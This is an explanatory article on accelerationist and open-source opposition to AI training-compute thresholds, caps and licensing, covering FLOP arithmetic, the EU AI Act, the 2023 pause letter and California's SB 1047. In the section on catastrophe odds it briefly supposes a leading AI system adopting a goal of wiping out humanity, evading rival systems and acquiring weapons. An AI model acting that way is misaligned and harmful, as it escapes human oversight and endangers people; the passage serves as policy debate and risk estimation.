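# Accelerationist and open-source opposition to limits on AI training compute

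## What a limit on training compute is

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have used this number to decide which models need special rules, on the theory that models trained with the most compute are the most capable and so potentially the most dangerous. Investors, researchers and open-source advocates have opposed such rules from the start. The dispute began in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems, and was still going in December 2026. Most of the rules would require developers of very large models to report on them or test them. A few proposals would forbid the training itself, so it matters which kind of rule each critic had in mind.

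### Counting the operations

A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer works through a huge body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The computer does this through additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs in the training run.

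The abbreviation is easily confused with the one chip makers use for speed, which has nearly the same letters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip that can do 312 trillion operations per second. After a week at that speed, it has done about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Rules about training compute use this total, which a law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares to the distance a car has travelled.

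Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For today's language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the two parts of a training step. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

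In July 2024, for example, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its size as 405 billion parameters and its training text as 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure Meta reports. Training the model would have kept about 200,000 A100 chips busy for a week at full speed, which real training runs don't reach. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, at 3.1 × 10^23 and Google's PaLM, from 2022, at 2.5 × 10^24, so Llama 3.1 405B took about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3.

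Because the formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a big model trained on little. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, puts the training compute of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at 1.7 × 10^24 operations, from 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. That is more than five times GPT-3's total, though Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones. Trinity Large, also listed in the paper, has 400 billion parameters, almost as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but uses 13 billion at a time. Its training took 1.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of Llama's.

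There is no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. Developers usually train a model in one long run, called pre-training, and then refine it in shorter stages, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total when they wrote, and developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to produce artificial training data. In 2024 the choice seldom changed a model's total by much, but Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

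### Thresholds, licences and caps

A compute figure such as 10^25 has no effect until a law ties a requirement or a ban to it. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer may still train a model but must do something, such as report it to a government or test it for dangerous abilities. A licence is permission that a developer needs from an authority before training or releasing a model. The authority can refuse it, and a compute figure may determine who has to apply. A compute cap is an amount of training compute above which the law forbids training.

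Suppose a government had set a threshold, a licence requirement or a cap at 10^25 operations while Meta was planning Llama 3.1 405B. Under the threshold, Meta would have notified the government, run some tests and carried on. Under the licence requirement, it would have had to wait for the government's decision. Under the cap, it would have had to stop training after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through, or build a smaller model.

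The American and European laws that set compute figures for AI developers use them as thresholds. One US rule does attach a prohibition to a compute figure, but it restricts investment and does not stop anyone from training a system. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs* that since January 2025 the Treasury Department has barred certain American investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10^25 operations to train.

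Licensing has only been proposed. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, a power close to licensing, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). "Cap" is now also used in a second sense. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This cap would limit a way of developing AI and could apply at any amount of training compute.

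### Why regulators chose compute

The main attraction of a compute limit is that developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, if they know how large the model will be and how much text it will train on. European guidelines rely on this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the 10^25 threshold or they expect it to. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the guidelines justify this requirement on the grounds that companies must allocate computing resources for large training runs in advance. Capability tests have to wait until the model exists, and user counts until people are using it.

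Compute also tracks cost. More operations require more chips for more hours, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies without anyone having to define a small company. But computation gets cheaper over time, so a fixed threshold comes to cover less expensive training runs. To account for this, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered only models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the cost condition changed nothing at first, since any run above 10^26 operations would have cost more than $100 million anyway. The condition would have begun to exempt models only as prices fell.

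The third reason, and the one opponents attack most, is that compute roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors. The model's practical abilities track compute less smoothly. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in three sizes on about 15 trillion tokens each, which by the formula took 7.2 × 10^23 operations for the smallest, 6.3 × 10^24 for the middle one and 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects, they scored 48.3%, 66.4% and 73.3%. More compute meant a better model within this family, which shared one recipe, but the pattern can fail between companies. Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B, with 340 billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens, took nearly three times the compute of the middle Llama but scored lower, at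 62.7%.

Training algorithms also improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that these improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that pace held, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, and a model with that ability would fall below even the European threshold. This is a reason to lower a threshold over time. Heim and Koessler say there are also reasons to raise it, because regulators may learn that models above it are fairly harmless, and because cheaper computation brings more small developers within reach of it.

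Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and want to use it as a first filter, to identify which models a regulator should examine. Tests of those models would then determine what precautions a developer must take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same view. Mistakes matter less with a filter, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some tests and paperwork. Under a cap, the same mistake would prevent the model from being trained at all, so no later test could correct it. The usual case for thresholds therefore does little to support a cap. Advocates of a cap have to show that training above the line is too dangerous to allow.

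### Where the lines stand

The table sets Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, against the best-known lines.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Kind | Llama 3.1 405B | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | Threshold | Below | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Threshold | 3.8 times the line | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, plus a cost test | Threshold | Below | Vetoed in September 2024 |
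| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Threshold | Below | In force since January 2026 |
| Proposed international agreement | 10^24 | Cap | 38 times the line | Proposal only |

President Joe Biden's executive order set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Both figures were temporary, to be used until the Department of Commerce could write a fuller technical definition. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

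The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers may argue that their model is an exception, and the Commission may add models from below the threshold. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that they are not exempt from the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Meta therefore gains no exemption from those duties by giving Llama 3.1 405B away. The duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's power to enforce them a year later, but EUbusiness notes that developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began, as Llama 3.1 405B was.

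The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to postpone its rules on high-risk uses of AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists eight changes, none of which alters the 10^25 threshold. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, finds that they did not roll back anything already in force.

In the United States, the surviving thresholds are in state law. New York and Illinois have followed California in passing laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The future of these laws depends partly on the federal government. In December 2025 Trump issued an order against state AI laws, which The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes as hitting California hardest. A bipartisan House draft would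 override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress had not agreed on a federal framework as of 19 November 2026 (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, 2026).

The 10^24 cap comes from a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, published in 2025. No government has adopted the cap. It is far below the other thresholds, and Qwen3-8B, the small model from the earlier example, would exceed it.

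### The opponents, and the word "accelerationist"

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and sat on Meta's board. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist during the debates of 2023 and 2024, when the company was releasing the Llama models, and left at the end of 2025 to start a company. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded the Google Brain research team, ran AI Fund, which builds start-ups, and DeepLearning.AI, which sells courses. Sara Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that sells language models, when she published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. Heim and Koessler respond to it directly, granting some of her points but objecting that she misdescribes what thresholds are for. Dean Ball, a policy writer, was at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, during the debate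 over SB 1047 and worked in the Trump White House for part of 2025. Of these people's employers, Meta had the most obvious stake, since its Llama 3.1 405B model is well above the European compute threshold.

People often call the whole group accelerationists. The term comes from political theory, where accelerationism was the idea of speeding up capitalism and technology to transform society. Around 2022, an online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, adopted the word for the view that faster technological progress is good and that attempts to slow AI down do harm. Andreessen accepts the label and declared his belief in accelerationism in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. The label fits LeCun and Ng less well, because they argue mainly for open research and wide access to models.

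Ball (2025) complained that AI policy was splitting into "accelerationist" and "safetyist" camps. By October 2025 he was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He thought the split made compromise impossible and led each camp to fixate on a few famous fights and miss the other laws that states were passing. His example on the accelerationist side was the worry over SB 53, a law he considered not very harmful and in many ways good.

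## 2023: Regulate uses, not the size of models

### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* began the dispute on 22 March 2023. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments were to impose the pause if the laboratories didn't agree to it. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

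The pause would have been a temporary cap with no numerical limit. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, and the letter gave no other measure of "more powerful", so a laboratory could not have calculated in advance whether its next model would be allowed.

Ng and LeCun replied in a video discussion that April, preserved in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. Ng mostly argued that a pause would hurt the people who stood to benefit from better models. People were already building tools for education and health care on models like GPT-4, and a better model would improve all of them. He also thought a pause couldn't be carried out, because laboratories and countries were competing too hard to stop voluntarily, and he said a law forcing them to stop would be terrible innovation policy. He preferred more safety research, auditing and public money for basic science.

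LeCun favoured regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs, cars and aeroplanes. He saw no point in restricting research and development, as the letter proposed, because research produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. The first cars had poor brakes and no seatbelts, and people added safety features as the dangers became clear. Nobody yet had a blueprint for a machine with human-level intelligence, so in his view working out how to make one safe was like designing seatbelts before anyone had built a car.

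But it isn't obvious whether GPT-4 counts as research or a product under LeCun's distinction. Later in the same conversation, he said that OpenAI was doing product development, not research, and that whether to stop product development was an open question. If OpenAI was developing products, then the letter was aimed at products too, and LeCun disagreed with it about timing. He wanted rules to begin when a company releases a model, while the signatories wanted them to begin before training.

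Ng did accept limits on research when the research itself is dangerous, but he denied that AI research was. He thought biologists were right to agree on containment rules for some recombinant DNA experiments at Asilomar, California, in 1975, because a pathogen can escape from a laboratory and no government can then switch it off. He saw no realistic risk of an AI system escaping for decades at least, and he pointed out that governments can order companies to shut down their servers. That last point doesn't apply to open-weight models, because no single company can turn off a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

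No major laboratory paused. By the autumn the debate had moved on to thresholds, which President Biden's executive order introduced in October, but some critics still attacked caps. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, said in November that compute caps on AI models were like caps on the size of databases or on the number of transistors in electronics. The programmer Simon Willison reposted the remark on his blog. Chollet favoured regulating reckless applications and monopolistic behaviour by the companies selling language models, rather than the technology itself. His comparison is fair for a cap, but the executive order was closer to a law requiring the owners of the very largest databases to report them and test their security, which sounds much more reasonable.

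Ng did object to these lighter duties. That same month, in *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023), he complained that the EU's draft AI Act would impose onerous reporting requirements on developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on, even when the developer meant to give the model away. France and Germany had just objected to those provisions, and Ng thought they had good reason to.

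### Motors and models

Ng set out his position most fully in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). The forum met on 6 December to discuss AI risk. Other speakers included Bengio, Martin Casado of a16z, and Malo Bourgon, the head of the institute that later drafted the 10^24 cap, according to *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office.

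The statement rests on a distinction between a technology and an application. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car built with one is an application. A regulator can work out what might go wrong with a blender, but a motor has too many possible uses for anyone to regulate it sensibly without knowing what it will drive. Ng compares a trained AI model to the motor. It becomes an application when engineers use it to build something for a purpose, such as medical diagnosis, and he wants rules to apply at that point.

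He then objects to the executive order's use of training compute to judge risk, and draws an analogy with motors. A 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a powerful blender, but either could go into a dangerous medical device, an armed drone or the machinery of a laboratory making a bioweapon. Governments therefore regulate medical devices, weapons and biological products rather than regulating motors by horsepower. Small and large AI models can likewise both give bad medical advice or produce disinformation.

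Ng would base duties on what an application does and how many people it reaches, not on compute. A chat service with 100 million users can spread far more misinformation than a research project with 100, and the company running it can afford lawyers. He compares this approach to American workplace safety rules, which are stricter for large employers. He would also require the biggest platforms to open their data to government agencies, academics and journalists, and would fund government scientists to estimate the risks of AI properly.

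Ng concedes that people can build more dangerous things with large motors than with small ones, but he objects that horsepower is a bad measure of risk. Supporters of thresholds mostly say the same of compute, which is why Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter. A filter can be useful even if some small models are dangerous and most large ones are harmless. Ng's comparison with motors does not refute this use of compute, because it shows neither that large models are no more likely than small ones to have dangerous abilities nor that the filter's burdens outweigh its benefits.

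The comparison with motors also fails in one respect, because a more capable language model may supply some of the knowledge needed to build a weapon, while a bigger motor only turns a heavier load and somebody else has to build the weapon around it. Nor can a model's developer check its uses one at a time, as a maker of blenders could. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, because people will use it in health care today and in space exploration tomorrow. He thought governments had to regulate the model itself, because the most extreme risks came from it, and regulate applications to address ordinary risks, and he saw no conflict in doing both.

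Ng's own measure, reach, works well for misinformation, where the harm grows with the audience, but badly for weapons, where one user can be enough. It is also hard to apply to open-weight models, whose developers may not know how many people are running them. But it would cover some things a compute threshold misses, such as a popular companion app built on a small model that manipulates lonely people, which is close to an example Ng gives. Because the two measures suit different harms, the case for regulating only applications depends heavily on how seriously one takes extreme harms.

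### How likely is a catastrophe?

Ng told the senators that he could see no plausible path from AI to human extinction. To show how one might estimate the risk, he broke a scenario into three steps and guessed at the probability of each over the next 100 years:

- A leading AI system goes wrong and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
- Other leading AI systems fail to notice it or stop it: less than 1%.
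- The system gains the means to kill everyone, for instance through nuclear weapons: less than 1%.

Multiplying them gives 0.1% × 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10 million. Ng notes that at that rate, we would expect this kind of extinction about once in a billion years.

Ng calls the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, and small changes to them make a very large difference. The multiplication is valid only if the second and third numbers are the chances of those steps given that the earlier ones have already happened. If a leading system has gone wrong, rivals that companies trained by similar methods may have the same fault, and a system able to get past them may also be good at getting hold of weapons. Someone who accepts Ng's 0.1% for the first step but puts each of the others at 50% gets 1 in 4,000, which is 2,500 times his answer, though neither figure comes from data. With about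 eight billion people alive, Ng's figure implies an average of 800 deaths over the century, and the other implies two million. A modest reporting duty would be hard to justify by the first figure but easy to justify by the second, if it did anything to reduce the risk.

Researchers can better test the risk of bioweapons, because they can run experiments on parts of the problem. Ng compared asking an AI model for help with a bioweapon to asking ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal. The advice may be sensible, but winning is still hard. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think making a weapon would also be hard, even with such advice. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies would be producing many new cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly equipped terrorist could make a dangerous organism.

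*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a working laboratory, attempting tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

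This is good evidence for Ng's view of the models of that time, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all, because so few people finished. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced a beginner's chances or more than doubled them.

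Models have improved since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers making known weapons. Anthropic judged that it had not reached the higher one, for new weapons, because its weaknesses still limited how far it could replace scarce human experts. The company released it with extra safeguards on biology. The classification is a company's judgement about what precautions to take, and it doesn't measure how many beginners would succeed in a laboratory with the model's help. Beginners also aren't the only concern, and a trial on novices can't measure how much AI helps people with laboratory experience. In the same month, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked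 scientists who were using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

Ng's Olympic comparison was reasonably accurate for about two years, but Anthropic now takes precautions on the assumption that it no longer is. This supports testing models before release, since a law against bioweapons punishes people only after they have tried to make one. It is a weaker argument for compute thresholds, because Anthropic reached its judgement by testing what the model could do.

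### Who gains from rules

The other main objection of 2023 was that rules on AI models would mostly help the biggest AI companies. Economists call it regulatory capture when established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors.

Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year in lawyers, tests and reports. A company with $5 billion in sales would spend 0.1% of that on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in sales would spend half. Some start-ups would close and others would never open. If having fewer rivals was worth more than $5 million a year to the big company, it would have a reason to support the law. It would also have a reason to make voters afraid of AI, because politicians are more likely to pass such laws when voters are frightened. In his Senate statement, Ng accused large companies of promoting fear to get licensing or reporting requirements that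 would "pull up the ladder" behind them.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Andreessen put the same idea in terms of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported American Prohibition in the 1920s because they thought alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers profited by selling it illegally. Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. It was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he says those banks grew much larger after it passed.

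The obvious target of the accusation was OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI in May 2023, as Shin (2023) recalls in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. No law yet used a compute threshold, so Andreessen was arguing against restrictions on AI development in general. He wanted big companies and start-ups to build as fast as they could and open-source developers to face no regulatory barriers. He wanted governments to prosecute crimes committed with AI, ban new harmful uses as they arose, and use AI for defence. He also argued that restrictions would help China.

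That October, LeCun told the Financial Times that companies calling for regulation "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", and attributed their demands to a belief that only they could be trusted with the technology. He compared regulating the most advanced models in 2023 to regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. At the end of the month he named Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the people he had in mind. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports his warning that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

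AI could be dangerous even if all these accusations were true. Andreessen partly admits this when he says that the bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right", and that attacking people's motives isn't enough. But a few paragraphs later he calls AI risk a cult and says that safety researchers are paid to be doomers. Financial interest also explains some people's support for limits better than others'. When LeCun was asked in April why Bengio had signed the pause letter, he called Bengio a very good friend and attributed the signature to his politics, particularly his distrust of companies that control a technology for profit.

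How much a rule favours big companies depends on who has to follow it. A licence that every developer needed would hurt small ones badly. Training runs above the executive order's threshold cost more than $100 million, so an extra $5 million for compliance would have added at most 5%. Small firms could still have suffered indirectly if the duties had led Meta to stop giving its models away, since many of them build on open-weight models trained by large companies. A cap set at the level of the best existing model holds back the leading company while its rivals catch up. Six months without anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have been worse for OpenAI than for most of its competitors, so the capture argument is weak against the pause letter.

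The critics also had money at stake. TIME reported that a16z, Andreessen's firm, had backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, and those companies would benefit from the freedom Andreessen was asking for. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, pointed out that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he gets richer as AI succeeds. Meta, LeCun's employer, was competing with OpenAI and Google by giving its models away. a16z has since become more political. Its *The Precautionary Empire* repeats the Baptists-and-bootleggers argument and gives it as the firm's reason for setting up its own policy and political programme.

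## 2024: California's SB 1047 and the first reasoning models

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have put a compute threshold into state law. The Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly followed in late August by 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener had amended the bill several times before it passed, and some of the best-known objections applied to one version but not the next.

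### What the bill required

The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations if that computing cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. This fine-tuning threshold was nearly 80% of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. From 2027, a state agency would have revised both compute thresholds every year.

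Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. If a violation did harm or put the public in imminent danger, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations.

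The bill's compute threshold did not cap training, and developers did not need a licence. But the bill required more than reporting, because it barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The June version came closer to a cap because it also barred them from starting to train a covered model if such a risk remained, but the final version dropped that restriction.

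### Would the line have reached start-ups?

Wiener (2024) insisted in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the bill would affect only large laboratories. (Y Combinator funds very young start-ups.) a16z (2024) replied in a letter on 2 August that the bill's compute threshold would soon reach start-ups because the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1 times a year. It expected the number of covered models to at least triple within the year.

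If training compute grows 4.1 times a year, the biggest developers will reach the threshold of 10^26 operations quickly. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so a run would have to be about 2.6 times bigger to reach the threshold, which would take about eight months at that rate. A start-up training at 10^24 operations would need a hundredfold increase, which would take a little over three years.

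Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) miscounted the models that SB 1047 already covered. It said that GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the bill's compute threshold, and that no model had done so sixteen months earlier. But it used the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. These three models were trained from scratch, so their threshold was 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, knew of no model above that threshold even at the end of 2024, so the correct count was zero.

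a16z also wrote that even early-stage start-ups routinely have training costs above $100 million. Its evidence was that many start-ups, including several it had funded, had raised more than that from investors. Money raised has to pay for salaries, data and many training runs, while the bill looked at the computing cost of one model. Wiener was a bit loose here too, since nothing in the bill exempted a start-up that did spend $100 million on a single run. A few newcomers, such as xAI and Mistral, were already training models close to the frontier.

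The cost condition would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price then halved, a developer would have to pass 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered, and 4 × 10^26 after another halving. So falling prices alone could not bring a start-up under the bill. The state agency could not change the $100 million figure, which would rise only with inflation, although a16z complained that the agency would have too much freedom to change the thresholds.

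a16z drew a parallel with the American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted the sale of "supercomputers" to certain countries and would apply to today's smartphones. Those controls measured speed rather than total operations, so they covered any machine that was fast enough, however cheap. By a16z's own figure, an iPhone 14 does 15.8 trillion operations per second, so it would have to run for about 200,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. Still, the example shows that a fixed threshold can become badly outdated, which is a good reason to revise thresholds or attach a cost condition, as the bill did.

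a16z was right to expect fast growth in the number of models above a fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26 as of April 2025. To forecast the rest of the decade, they projected AI's total compute use, set aside a share for training, and divided that share among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. They estimate that by the end of 2028 there will be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90% ranges).

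That would be a lot of work for the European regulator, whose threshold is 10^25 with no cost condition. It is weaker evidence about start-ups, because Kumar and Manning count models, not companies, and one large company can release several models a year. They also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

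### Better algorithms and an older draft

In June, Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, had made a different argument in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). He pointed out that algorithms keep improving, so a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would soon match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. He concluded that the threshold would quickly cover many more models and hurt small developers.

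The premise is right but the conclusion is wrong, because a model that takes less compute to train falls below a fixed compute threshold, not above it.

Midha's conclusion would have followed from an earlier draft of the bill. The April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. A model as good as the best of 2024 would therefore have stayed covered however cheap it became to train, and small developers would eventually have built such models. They could have claimed an exemption for a model no more capable than one that clearly lacked dangerous abilities, but start-ups still had a reason to worry. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* lists this worry among those Wiener tried to address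 with his amendments.

The bill's 5 June text struck out the clause and added the $100 million condition. In an interview a16z published on 19 June, Midha still criticised the bill for the deleted clause, although the interviewer asked him about the $100 million condition, which was part of the same set of amendments.

Midha thought the dollar figure was no better. He asked whether it should include data, researchers' salaries and earlier training runs, and feared that big companies with lawyers would shape the answers. The bill's June text had settled most of this by counting only the cost of computing, as reasonably assessed by the developer at average cloud prices, though it was less clear about failed runs.

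### Open models and modified copies

The open-source objection was stronger. In April, Ball warned in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* that the bill could make it nearly impossible to release a frontier model openly. Developers would have to monitor users, or at least have strong incentives to, and be able to cut them off, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model. Ball also doubted that anyone could guarantee the good behaviour of a general-purpose tool, and asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had first had to guarantee that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

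The April text gave him reason to worry about shutdown. It required a developer to be able to stop all copies of a model on computers in the possession of "a person", without saying which person. Read broadly, this meant Meta would have had to be able to switch off a copy on a stranger's machine. The June text narrowed the duty to computers held by the developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster, and made an exception for openly licensed copies. Later that month an Assembly committee simplified the wording again, and a16z complained in August that it still didn't clearly limit the duty to models under the developer's control. The final text did include that limit, which Wiener said had always been his intention.

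Under SB 1047, a company that released a covered model would have kept its duties for versions that others fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, on the theory that the company had done most of the work. Midha compared this to holding a car maker liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported the bill but had doubts about this part of it. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) points out that OpenAI's models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, while leaked figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion, 65 million times as many. The committee said it wasn't clear that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much possible fine-tuning. Its remedy was to let the state revise the figure as evidence came in.

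Wiener's final text required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than guarantee safety, and it did not hold them responsible for harms from information people could easily find elsewhere. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, by the bill's sponsors, said that developers could still release any covered model openly if they tested it and reached a reasonable judgement about its safety.

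That reply is adequate for a model too weak to help with a critical harm. With a more dangerous model, a company that keeps the parameters private can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Publishing the parameters gives up these controls and lets users remove any built-in safeguards. The bill would therefore have been harder on open developers than on closed ones, increasingly so as models became more capable. Whether that is a fault depends on how much damage one thinks an open model could do. In 2024 the bill would not have covered any open model, as even Llama 3.1 405B was trained with only 38% of the bill's compute threshold.

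### Who wanted the bill?

Midha called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture", repeating the charge that Andreessen and LeCun had made in 2023. This time the charge was aimed at an actual bill, with lists of supporters and opponents.

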